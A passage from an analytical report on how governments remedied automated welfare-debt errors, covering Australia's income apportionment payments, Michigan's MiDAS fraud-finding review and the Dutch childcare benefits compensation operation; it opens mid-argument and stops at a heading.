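The guidance would have ruled out the department's exception for people who wanted an immediate decision, even though the department turned out to be right about the law. That seems acceptable, because an agency cannot know that it will win, and Human Services had also been confident about averaging. An agency that records which interpretation it used in each case can find those cases after an appeal. The department also got a final answer within 22 months by openly contesting FTXB, whereas the government had spent years keeping the legality of averaging out of court.

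### From 100,000 cases to more than five million debts

In early 2023 Services Australia put the number of affected cases at about 100,000. By August it had counted about 108,000, mainly paused requests for reviews or explanations and files that might become debts. These were cases it was already dealing with, but most of the people affected had paid their debts years earlier and had no reason to have an open case.

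In December 2023, Anderson criticised both agencies for doing so little to find out how widespread the error was, and recommended that they examine a statistically sound sample of decisions from 2003 to 2020. They did, and the estimate rose more than fiftyfold. Klapdor reports 5.3 million debts, held by 2.9 million people and worth $4.3 billion. Anderson (2025) cites slightly higher government figures of 5.5 million debts and 3 million people in a submission to a Senate committee, *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.2) Bill 2025*. People had already repaid about 97% of the debts.

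These figures describe debts that may contain the error. The sampling suggested that 37% of them would stay the same after recalculation, but staff could recalculate only a small proportion of the sampled cases because the records were too thin. Most of the recalculated debts were lower, and in a few cases the government owed the person money. But Katy Gallagher, one of the ministers responsible, stressed that apportionment had given up to a third of the people affected a smaller debt. Ministers also said the median debt was $330 and the debts were 19 years old on average, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*.

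The age of the debts made individual recalculation unrealistic for most people. Few would still have payslips from a casual job in 2006.

### Making the old calculations lawful

Part of the government's solution was retrospective validation, which is legislation that makes past unlawful decisions lawful. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* became law on 4 December 2025. It covers employment income from 1 July 1991 to 6 December 2020, and treats decisions as never having been invalid merely because officials apportioned that income.

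The validation excludes the income averaging done under Robodebt and preserves existing claims based on general law, which judges rather than Parliament have developed. It also does not protect a debt that is wrong for another reason, such as an official typing in the wrong wage.

The same Act tells officials how to treat old income in new decisions. They must use the fortnight in which the person earned it, if they can identify that from the information they hold. If they can't, but they know the pay period, they must apportion the income. They use the fortnight of payment only as a last resort. Apportionment, which was previously unlawful, is therefore the standard fallback when officials review the debts it created. Six months later, the High Court approved a reading under which officials who couldn't identify when income was earned would use the date of payment, without apportioning.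 Because of the Act, that reading appears to matter much less for new reviews.

Validation helps an operator that cannot reconstruct millions of decisions, because it removes doubt about whether each one still stands. It removes the legal fault but leaves the person's debt unchanged. Someone who had paid $500 too much in 2008 could no longer argue that the calculation was unlawful, but could instead apply for a payment.

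### Payments of up to $600

The Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme opened on 30 January 2026 and closes to applications on 29 January 2027. People whom special circumstances prevented from applying may get another year, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*. It is an application-based scheme, meaning that it pays only people who come forward. Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* gives the amounts:

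| Payment | Size of the original debt |
|---|---|
| The whole debt | Below $200 |
| $200 | At least $200 but below $2,000 |
| $400 | At least $2,000 but below $5,000 |
| $600 | $5,000 and above |

A person with several eligible debts can claim for each. The payments are tax-free and do not count as income under the benefit rules.

The payment depends on the size of the debt, not the error, so it can be too high or too low. Chaplin's original debt of $911.98 would bring a payment of $200, nearly twice what apportionment had added. But if apportionment had turned a $1,200 debt into an $1,800 one, the person would also get $200, a third of the excess. Someone whose debt was too small because of apportionment could also receive a payment.

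Accepting the money means giving up any legal claim against the government over the use of apportionment for that debt, but it doesn't cancel the debt. CSMC's *Do you have a Centrelink debt?*, a leaflet from an organisation for single mothers, warns that Services Australia may ask people to start repaying again. Applying without accepting an offer does not affect the right to have the debt reviewed.

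The scheme's eligibility rules exclude some people entirely. The validation goes back to 1991, but the payments cover only debts for periods from 20 September 2003 onwards. The scheme also excludes people who were underpaid because of apportionment and so never had a debt. Anderson had warned in 2023 that excluding underpaid people from any remedy would be unfair.

Neither agency appears to have published how many people have applied or received payments. By September 2026 Services Australia had begun sending decisions. Take-up may be low because the average debt is about two decades old, most people have repaid theirs, and those who have left the benefit system may need to create an online account or telephone to apply. Austaxpolicy's *Australian Government to waive 1.2 million welfare debts* reports that the government gave two welfare organisations $400,000 each to help people through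 the process.

It also seems to have budgeted for many people not claiming. The median debt is $330, so at least half of the 5.3 million debts are large enough for a payment of $200 or more. Those payments would cost at least $530 million if all of those debts were eligible and everyone applied, but the whole reform package was worth $300 million.

### The argument over a general waiver

In 2023 Anderson suggested that the fairest remedy might be to waive the debts on a large scale instead of recalculating more than 100,000 of them. He argued that people had already waited too long. He also recognised that a waiver alone would not help those who had already repaid, and said the agencies would have to tell them about their other rights.

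The government argued that waiving every potentially affected debt would be unfair to people who had to repay other social security or Commonwealth debts. Ministers described apportionment as a "genuine misinterpretation of the law" that had spared people paperwork. Its effects were often small, and the sampling suggested that most people would still have owed something under a lawful calculation.

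Anderson replied that the comparison overlooked a difference between the two groups, since only one had debts that an agency had calculated unlawfully. He said it might therefore be fair to treat them differently, especially after years of uncertainty for people with little money. He accepted that the payments would provide some relief, but doubted that twelve months was enough to reach everyone eligible.

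Cancelling outstanding debts would help with only about 3% of the total, or roughly 165,000 debts. To treat the other 97% equally, the government would have had to refund them, as it did under Robodebt, at a cost of up to $4.3 billion. Much of that money would have gone to people who really had been overpaid. There is a fairly strong case for cancelling the remaining debts, because it would be cheap and would spare people a review based on missing records. Refunding everything is harder to justify than it was under Robodebt, where averaging could create a large debt for someone who owed nothing.

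The government raised the general threshold for waiving small debts from $200 to $250. It expected this to remove or prevent about 1.2 million debts in 2025–26, whether or not apportionment had affected them.

### Convictions based on apportioned income

Anderson's most serious objection concerned people convicted of welfare fraud. Prosecutors had used apportioned figures to show how much money defendants had obtained. In November 2023 they told Services Australia that two people convicted in such cases were still in custody. Anderson pointed out that even if most of these defendants had been overpaid by some amount, the prosecution must prove all the material facts beyond reasonable doubt. A court might have convicted someone of taking money they had not received.

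The bill did not appear to deal with these convictions directly, and the scheme excludes debts for which a court has found the person guilty of fraud. Services Australia says that a prosecution requires evidence of fraudulent behaviour, and that an error in the amount does not change the person's intent. This is reasonable where other evidence makes the intent clear, but less convincing where the court relied partly on the size of the supposed overpayment to find dishonesty or decide the sentence.

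The government has contacted some of the people whose prosecutions were affected. Otherwise, a convicted person has to start an appeal, and can ask Services Australia to recalculate the debt for use in that appeal. So the people with the most to lose from the error depend on individual appeals, while people with ordinary debts can apply for a payment through a website.

### What the tribunal noticed and what it missed

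Kyrou identified the apportionment issue after presiding over the test case. The tribunal's other notice so far began when a registry staff member saw a pattern in appeals from people receiving family benefits. The tax office had been taking their tax refunds to pay off alleged benefit debts. Kyrou (2025), in *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025*, explains that software took the refunds without considering anyone's circumstances, even if the person had already agreed with Services Australia to repay in instalments or to pause repayment. Some applicants said they had been counting on the refund to pay for school or medical expenses.

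When these people appealed, the Department of Social Services argued that the tax office had made the decision, and the tax office argued that the tribunal had no power to review it. In some cases the tax office then returned the refund, and the applicant withdrew. As with the Robodebt settlements, these applicants got their money back without a ruling that could help anyone else. The tax office carried out about 185,000 of these transactions in 2023–24 and 156,000 the following year.

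This time the people in charge learned of the pattern. The tax office acknowledged that the shortcomings were significant and needed urgent attention. It had already been working on them with other agencies since May 2024, before the notice. In July 2025 it explained on its website how to ask for a fresh decision. The Council opened an inquiry in November, which was still going on in July 2026. According to the Administrative Review Council's *Recovery by the Commissioner of Taxation of Family Assistance Debts Inquiry*, its scope includes the law and the agencies' procedures.

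Carney thinks the reforms are better at protecting individuals than at dealing with systemic harm, where he calls their potential promising but untested. He points out that people may not know that software made the decision about them, and that the workings of a future scheme could remain secret. He also asks what would happen if a scheme had Robodebt's faults but was lawful, since averaging ended only with a ruling on its legality.

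A reporting duty also depends on enough people appealing, so a tribunal can easily miss an error that affects fewer people. Outside lawyers noticed the 964 unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework, but the tribunal did not. The old tribunal was still hearing appeals when the cancellations stopped in July 2024, so they do not show that the new duty failed. But if these job seekers had appealed at the rate estimated for Robodebt, about one person in 970, the tribunal would have received only about one appeal.

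## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: re-examining the cases nobody appealed

In a review that ended in August 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70% of them.

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance programme, under federal rules, to pay people who have lost their jobs. The Michigan findings came from the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided fraud cases by computer from October 2013 to August 2015.

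### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

MiDAS applied fixed rules that the agency called logic trees. A contractor, FAST Enterprises, wrote the code, but the agency controlled the rules. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by five of the people accused, describes how a case moved through the system:

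1. MiDAS flagged a case when a person's benefit claims did not match what an employer had reported.
2. It sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, with ten days to reply online or fourteen by post.
3. If the person did not reply in time, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Certain answers had the same result, even when the person also said that any false information was unintentional.
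4. It demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.
5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand for the full sum with interest.
6. If the person still did not pay, it arranged for the state and federal tax authorities to hand over their tax refunds. The agency could then take part of their wages.

Michigan Engineering's *Built by humans ruled by computers* (2019) describes a man named Russell whose supposed overpayment of $4,300 became a debt of about $22,000. Repaying the $4,300 plus a fourfold penalty comes to $21,500 before interest.

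Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS could not determine whether someone had meant to mislead the agency. The new questionnaire made this worse because, unlike an older version, it did not tell people what the agency suspected or warn them that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding.

Many people never saw the questionnaire. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the agency used MiDAS to search six years of earlier claims, some from 2007. By the time of the search, people had moved or stopped checking an online account they no longer needed. Some learned of the fraud finding only when a tax refund disappeared.

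The flags were often wrong because MiDAS averaged income over the weeks of a quarter, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in an earlier ruling. Robodebt also averaged income. Khadija Cole, one of the five plaintiffs, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014. MiDAS calculated an overpayment of $362 for each of the 13 weeks, or $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824.

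### What prompted the review

The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, turned off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. That stopped new computer-only findings but left the old ones in force. A 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan also records that the agency's head of policy had unsuccessfully recommended changing the fraud rules.

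In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told Moffet-Massey that a fraud decision required a full investigation and that an automated system could not make it. She replied that her staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit. The department formally found a violation that November.

By May 2016 the federal government had directed Michigan to re-examine all of its roughly 60,000 fraud cases and repay the penalties, according to WDET's *Levin* (2016). WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (2016) reported that $100 million in federal funding was at risk. The governor's office responded that state law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old. In reply, Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman pressing for the review, said the Department of Labor had advised that the limit did not apply where the state had ignored federal rules (Michigan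 Public, 2016).

Reopening the cases also threatened a source of revenue. The fund that received fraud penalties and interest had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators had just used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

Appeals provided some of the strongest evidence against MiDAS. In February 2016 the state's Auditor General reported that judges had upheld only 8% of appealed fraud findings. In the rest, they had reversed or modified the finding, dismissed the case or sent it back to the agency. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals of all kinds had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Even so, it took staff complaints to stop the automatic findings and federal pressure to reopen the old ones.

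Of the 67,739 fraud cases from these years, 4,955 (about 7%) were settled on appeal, and nobody appealed the other 62,784. The appeal rate was far higher than under Robodebt, where about 0.1% of debts reached a tribunal. But even if every Michigan appeal had succeeded, appeals would account for only about a tenth of the fraud findings that the agency or a judge eventually overturned.

### The review and its results

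In 2016 the agency began reviewing cases that the computer had decided alone. Levin then called for a review of the remaining cases, and in January 2017 the agency extended its review to cases that staff had also handled. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) credits him with raising the issue. A few weeks later, a settlement in *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal lawsuit by benefit claimants and advocacy groups, committed the agency to the review and required it to suspend collection and report its progress to the plaintiffs.

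Staff individually re-reviewed each affected decision before deciding whether to change it, and nobody had to apply. They asked whether the agency had overpaid the person and, if so, whether the person had tried to commit fraud. The approximate numbers below are based on the final percentages in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

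| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% (about 34,200) |
| By computer, then referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% (about 9,900) |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% (about 44,100) |

When evidence was missing, the agency's review decided in the claimant's favour. Where a finding depended on averaged wages, staff reversed it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to do. Under MiDAS, a claimant's failure to respond had been enough to establish fraud.

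Some people still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. For a $4,300 overpayment, reversing the fraud finding cancels a $17,200 penalty, but the person may still have to repay the $4,300.

The refunds totaled $20.8 million, or about $470 per reversed finding. The average is low because the agency had often collected nothing. When the agency was about halfway through the staff-handled cases, it owed a refund in only 13% of the reversals, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). For most people, the main benefit was therefore the removal of a debt and an accusation.

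Some people still had to act for themselves. Michelle Davison, another plaintiff, won a late appeal in May 2017, after the agency had reviewed her case. The agency mailed Kristen Mendyk a new decision in October 2016, but the letter came back as undeliverable. In April 2017, during bankruptcy proceedings, she signed an agreement admitting fraud and promising to pay $6,793.70. In the lawsuit, she said she had reported the wrong wages by mistake.

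### Why the error rate fell from 93% to 85%

Accounts of MiDAS, such as Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, often give its error rate as 93%. The figure comes from an early stage of the review. By the end of 2016, the agency had re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

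The 85% reversal rate covers all 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone. If the first 22,427 cases all belong to that group, the agency reversed about 13,200 of the other 17,800, or 74%. The 93% rate in the early cases was therefore a poor guide to the later ones, and nothing suggests that the agency chose the early cases at random. The 93% is easy to confuse with the audit's 92%, which concerns appeals.

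All these percentages describe fraud findings. They do not measure how much fraud MiDAS missed or how often it flagged someone wrongly, since some flags may have ended without a finding.

The number of cases changed too. Early counts put the total at 53,633, and in May 2017 the agency described about 20,000 cases as computer-only and 28,000 as involving staff. Three months later the computer-only count had doubled. An operator that budgets for a look-back from its first estimate may underestimate the work, as Australia's agencies did with income apportionment.

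### What the staff checks missed

A reversal rate of 44% is very high for decisions that involved staff. It is about half the rate for the computer-only cases, but the agency referred only some cases to investigators, so the two groups probably differed from the start. The lower rate therefore does not prove that staff prevented half of the errors.

Staff often had little chance to correct the software because they applied the same logic trees. If a person had not returned the questionnaire, the rules required a finding of fraud whether an official or MiDAS decided the case. In some cases staff did only clerical work. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in answers from old handwritten questionnaires and opened the fraud cases, and the software decided and closed them about four hours later.

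The agency reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 staff-handled cases it re-examined. Averaged wages explained 72% of those reversals. Other reasons, such as new information from the claimant or evidence that arrived after the decision, explained the rest, about 13% of all the cases reviewed. An official checking one file can notice a misread payslip but is unlikely to question a calculation that the agency has told everyone to use.

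CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised the agency, had proposed that an examiner review every decision the software recommended. Only examiners who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made it easier for busy staff to accept a recommendation than to reject it. The agency did not adopt even this check for its automatic decisions.

Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified mismatches, and the agency requires trained staff to investigate each case. These safeguards should help staff judge intent. For the averaging error, the Department of Labor's decision to disallow the method was more important.

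### The class action over what the refunds left out

The refunds returned money the agency had taken, but people had lost more. Carr lists foreclosed homes, repossessed cars, bankruptcies and damaged credit records, and reports that many people spent their refunds on the legal costs of fighting the fraud accusations.

In December 2014 the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, and he protested on time. It took his tax refund the following June, while the protest was still unresolved. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible for his benefits, cancelled its finding against him and returned the money. Bauserman and two others sued that year on behalf of everyone in the same position, arguing that the state had violated its constitution by taking their property without a fair hearing.

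The state argued that existing law already gave the plaintiffs other remedies. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) rejected that argument by four votes to three and allowed the plaintiffs to seek damages. But a 2019 ruling in the same case had already excluded most of the people they had hoped to represent. The court held then that the plaintiffs had six months to file from the date the state first took a person's property, which limited the class to people whose first seizure occurred on or after 9 March 2015.

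Mendyk, for example, lost $5,983.71 in wages and tax refunds between May 2014 and July 2016. Because the first seizure came before the cut-off, she would not qualify even for money taken after it. She says she did not learn of the fraud findings until 2017. A short filing deadline is especially harsh when the error includes failing to tell people what is happening to them.

The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022. The agency and the plaintiffs' lawyers compiled what they believed was a list of everyone eligible and how much each person had lost. People on the list still had to send in a registration form and a claim form in April 2023, about ten weeks after the notices went out. Anyone who agreed with the listed loss needed no further evidence, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance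 Agency* (2023).

Of the 8,205 people identified as eligible, 3,206 (39%) claimed. The other 4,999 received nothing from the settlement, and unless they had opted out, the judgment also ended their right to sue over the same wrong. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that about $13.2 million remained for claimants after legal fees and other costs, an average of roughly $4,100 each. After covering claimants' losses, the plan divided the rest of the main fund equally among them, giving each another $1,139. Because the fund was fixed, claimants received more when fewer people claimed.

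Claim forms made sense for the hardship awards, which went to 969 people for events such as bankruptcy and eviction that the agency could not have found in its own files. They were harder to justify for the basic losses. Some addresses were certainly out of date, but the state could have sent cheques to the people on its list and required forms only from those it could not reach. It had issued its 2017 refunds without requiring applications, as the Australian government later did with Robodebt.

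### The agency after MiDAS

In the *Zynda* settlement, the agency had said it would continue to delay collection while someone appealed a fraud finding. A similar problem arose with other overpayments during the pandemic. The settlement of a later class action, *Saunders*, offered refunds to people who had repaid benefits before the agency resolved their appeals. They too had to file a claim, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024).

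In July 2026 Michigan changed its rules for appealing and for seeking relief from repayment, according to The Alpena News' *What you need to know about changes to unemployment law* (2026). In October the state's attorney general sued the federal government for ending funding for improvements to the unemployment system (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *AG Nessel Sues Trump Administration for Terminating Funding for Unemployment Insurance System*, 2026).

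The agency launched MiUI, its replacement for MiDAS, on 9 November 2026. Bridge Michigan had reported in 2024 that the replacement should be fully working by 2025. Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that state officials want MiUI to automate routine steps so that staff can spend more time on complicated claims. How the software sorts claims is therefore important again, because staff may give little attention to a claim that it wrongly treats as routine.

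Staff were due to transfer historical and current claimant records to the new system during the week before its launch, according to *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon* (Briscoe, 2026). MiDAS had marked each stage of a case with either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant the software had acted. If the agency has kept those entries, it can still tell which old decisions an employee took part in.

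## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: fixed payments and individual reassessment

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Unlike Michigan's agency, the Dutch government had no list of fraud findings to work through, because several faults had harmed the parents and only some involved software. It asked parents to come forward, promised at least €30,000 to everyone it recognised as a victim, and assessed the cases one by one. By the end of 2025 it had spent about €6.9 billion, and thousands of parents were still waiting for a final settlement.

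### Three faults behind the debts

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and pay the rest of the childcare bill themselves. The tax authority's benefits department works out the final amount after the year ends and reclaims any excess.

From 2013 the department used a risk model that learned from earlier cases and scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. The selection was automated, but officials checked the highest-scoring parents and decided what happened next. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* reports that these officials received no explanation of a high score. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020.

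Fraud investigations of whole groups depended much more on people. A team set up in 2013 looked for childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud, and treated their customers as suspects too. In the best-known case, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, without first establishing that each parent had done something wrong. Officials could also attribute a parent's debt to intent or gross negligence, which ruled out an ordinary payment plan.

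The largest debts often came from a reading of the law under which the department reclaimed the whole year's benefit if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers 90%. The parent receives €9,000 and should pay €1,000, but can prove paying only €500. A proportional calculation would allow 90% of the €9,500 in proven costs, or €8,550, and the parent would repay €450. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent would have to repay the full €9,000.

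Computers helped to issue and collect these debts, but people had chosen the rule. Removing nationality from the risk model would have changed which parents officials checked, but a parent with a €500 shortfall would still have lost €9,000. The faults also affected overlapping but not identical groups. In Robodebt, the government could find most of the people affected by looking for one method of calculation, but no single marker would have found all the Dutch parents.

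### Courts that repeated the error

Robodebt appeals mostly stopped at a tribunal whose decisions bound nobody else. Dutch parents took their cases to the Council of State, the country's highest court for benefit disputes, which for years upheld the all-or-nothing reading. Its rulings guided the district courts, so the appeal system spread the error through the case law instead of correcting it. When a district judge did find a way to help a parent, the department could appeal and win.

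In cases that arose from the group investigations, the department also withheld some relevant documents from parents and judges. A parent might not know that officials had suspected the agency and had little evidence about the parent. A judge who saw one incomplete file at a time could easily miss that hundreds of people had received the same treatment.

A successful appeal nearly exposed the scandal in March 2017, when the Council of State ruled that the department had stopped the payments of a parent in the Eindhoven group without adequate grounds. That month Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser in the department and now the junior minister in charge of the recovery operation, wrote a memo concluding that the department had acted culpably and should compensate the parents concerned. Her managers did not follow the advice.

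The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading on 23 October 2019, although the law had not changed. It ruled that the department could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid, and had to weigh the consequences for the parent before reclaiming money. A parliamentary inquiry, in its December 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the statute had never required such harsh treatment, and that the administrative courts had neglected their duty to protect individuals.

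The courts then examined their own conduct. In October 2021, a working group of district judges published *Recht vinden bij de rechtbank* ("Finding justice at the district court"), which concluded that the district courts had followed the Council of State's strict line for too long and had not given parents the protection they needed. The following month, the Council of State's study, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare benefit cases"), concluded that the Council could and should have changed course earlier. The head of its judicial division apologised to the parents.

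Courts rarely make such frank admissions, but these came after the inquiry had already blamed the courts. They also did not help parents whose cases had closed. A Dutch benefit decision normally becomes final if nobody objects within six weeks, so most of the old debts stood until the government decided to compensate people.

### From 300 parents to a payment for every victim

Compensation began with the Eindhoven group. In November 2019 a committee led by former minister Piet Hein Donner found that the department had been biased against these parents as a group, and recommended compensating all of them. They were easy to find because officials had investigated them together. In March 2020 the committee reported similar treatment in other group investigations. The government later extended compensation to people harmed by the all-or-nothing rule and by the labels of intent or gross negligence.

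On 22 December 2020, five days after the inquiry reported, the government announced that every recognised victim would receive €30,000. Parents did not have to prove how much they had lost. According to *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ergin and Palmen, 2025), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the process starts with a quick check, followed by payment of the €30,000 and then a full individual assessment.

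Parents had to register for this by the end of 2023 unless they had a good reason for being late. The government mostly began contacting individuals after they had registered. Its recovery organisation assigned each parent a caseworker, and sent letters and made repeated phone calls to those it could not reach. The operation is therefore largely an application-based scheme with an individual re-review attached. The number of registrations does not measure how many affected parents never came forward.

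### Individual assessment of almost 70,000 applicants

The caseworker went through each benefit year, recorded the parent's own account and explained in writing what had happened. A committee of outside reviewers looked at any planned refusal, even if it concerned only one year. This took much longer than the first check. Palmen (2026), in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, the government's progress report for the end of 2025, gives these running totals:

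| Date | Parents registered | Assessments finished or waived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2021 | 31,325 | 1,607 |
| 2 December 2021 | 49,491 | 5,333 |
| 30 December 2022 | 59,417 | 20,435 |
| 31 December 2023 | 68,376 | 34,911 |
| 31 December 2024 | 69,251 | about 57,500 |
| 31 December 2025 | 69,577 | 69,218 |

By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 applicants (63%) as victims. Compensation covers the benefit the parent lost, plus 25% of that amount for financial harm and €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. If the total is below €30,000, the government raises it to €30,000.

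A parent who lost €9,000 and had problems for ten years would be due €21,250 under this formula, excluding interest and legal costs, and so receives €30,000. One who lost €40,000 over the same period would be due €60,000. The ten years run from the first bad news to the assessment decision, so each year of delay by the recovery organisation adds €1,000 to the amount due.

About 61% of recognised parents received no more than €30,000, while 1,864 received more than €90,000. The average was about €40,400.

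The quick check was a poor guide to the final result. About 14,740 parents, a third of everyone recognised, failed it but gained recognition in the full assessment. Palmen attributes this to the full assessment's extra time and information, and to the greater opportunity it gave parents to tell their story. If that is right, a fixed payment based on the quick check alone would have excluded thousands of victims. The full assessment may instead have been too generous, a possibility that became a political issue in 2026.

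Parents could object to the result, and 17% to 24% of them did, depending on the period. Across all its schemes, the recovery organisation had received 19,903 objections by the end of 2025 and still had 8,703 to deal with. It fully or partly upheld 37% of the objections on which it issued a formal decision. These objections mostly changed the amount or added a benefit year that nobody had assessed. Only 92 parents gained recognition as victims by objecting to the full assessment, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of Palmen's answers to the lower house of parliament.

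Many parents went to court just to get a decision. Judges had set the recovery organisation 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it missed 14,083 of them (79%). When a deadline is missed, the government may have to pay the parent a penalty, which is meant to speed up decisions. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. If an operator lacks the staff to decide in time, a penalty adds to its costs without producing the decision.

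### Claims for further loss

The standard formula cannot account for everything that followed from a large debt. Some parents lost their homes or businesses, became ill or could not work. They can claim compensation for these further losses, but they must apply again and have their case assessed individually.

Originally, a committee calculated each parent's actual loss. This was so slow that the remaining claims would have taken at least another ten to twenty years, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter that Palmen sent to parliament in July. Another route was through SGH, the Dutch initials of a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which worked out an amount based on the parents' own account of what had happened. The most seriously harmed parents had to go through the most procedures.

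The Council of State's advisory branch had criticised the operation as fragmented, because each scheme issued its own decisions and each decision could lead to another dispute. In late 2024 the government asked a committee led by Chris van Dam, who had chaired the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, for urgent advice (Staatscourant, 2024). The committee reported in January 2025 in *Minder beloven, meer doen* ("Promise less, do more") (van Dam, Dortmans and Sibma, 2025).

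The government acted on several of its recommendations:

- It opened MijnHerstel, an online service where parents report what happened to them and receive an offer based on standard amounts. SGH uses the same principles, and both try to end a case with a signed settlement.
- It moved people out of the old committee's queue. Those who had not chosen a route by 1 September 2026 would by default go to MijnHerstel, though they could still switch to SGH.
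- It gave priority to about 2,500 objections about whether the person was a victim at all.
- It changed how it supplied case files. The average wait fell from 91 days in 2025 to 45 days in early 2026.

In the summer of 2026 it also introduced an individual calculation for people whose losses exceed the standard amounts. These parents must show that their benefit problems plausibly caused the loss and how large it was, a burden of proof that the standard amounts avoid.

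The new system's faster route, MijnHerstel, can make an offer in about a month, while SGH takes three times as long and has waiting lists in some regions. Yet Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five parents still choose SGH. They may well prefer talking to someone over filling in a form from the government that wrongly accused them.

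In September 2026 SGH was completing about 300 claims a month, and Palmen said it needed to complete at least 675. It had about 7,250 claims in July. At 300 a month, completing those alone would take until mid-2028.

### Debt relief

So that creditors would not take parents' compensation, the government gave recognised victims a one-year pause on debt collection, cancelled their debts to public bodies, and arranged for an organisation of municipal credit banks to pay off qualifying private debts. Public bodies could use their own records to cancel debts, but parents had to submit their private debts. By the end of 2025, the government had helped 99% of the parents with public debts, and 99% of those who had submitted private debts had received a decision.

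This part of the operation went fairly smoothly, probably because a debt is easier to verify than the effect of a benefit decision on someone's health or career. It worked less well abroad because the Dutch government cannot force foreign creditors to stop collecting. It did make an arrangement with Belgium, where about half of the 1,700 parents receiving support abroad live.

Municipalities also help families with matters such as housing, work and health. In October 2026, the government sent parliament a bill that would define the steps and deadlines for this support more clearly (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

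### Cost and expected completion

Of the €6.9 billion spent by the end of 2025, just over €1.7 billion went on the €30,000 payments and the awards from individual assessments. The rest went on debt relief, compensation for further losses, payments to children and former partners, municipal support and running the operation. The government expects the total to stay within the €11.6 billion it made available in 2025.

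The Dutch court of audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer, notes in its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) that correcting past mistakes, including these, takes a great deal of staff time while the ministry must also continue collecting taxes and paying benefits.

The biggest remaining task is settling claims for further loss. Parents had filed more than 20,000 by 1 June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000. It had settled or decided only about 3,300 by early 2026. The government aims to make a final offer to every eligible parent by the end of 2027, but 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), a letter from Palmen in October, acknowledges that slow progress on objections and further-loss claims has put this date at risk. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government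 is expected to miss the deadline, and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

The number of people entitled to compensation could still grow. Parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, describe a judgment, published on 25 November 2026, in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one recognised parent. The children of other victims may now bring similar claims.

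### The argument over the €30,000

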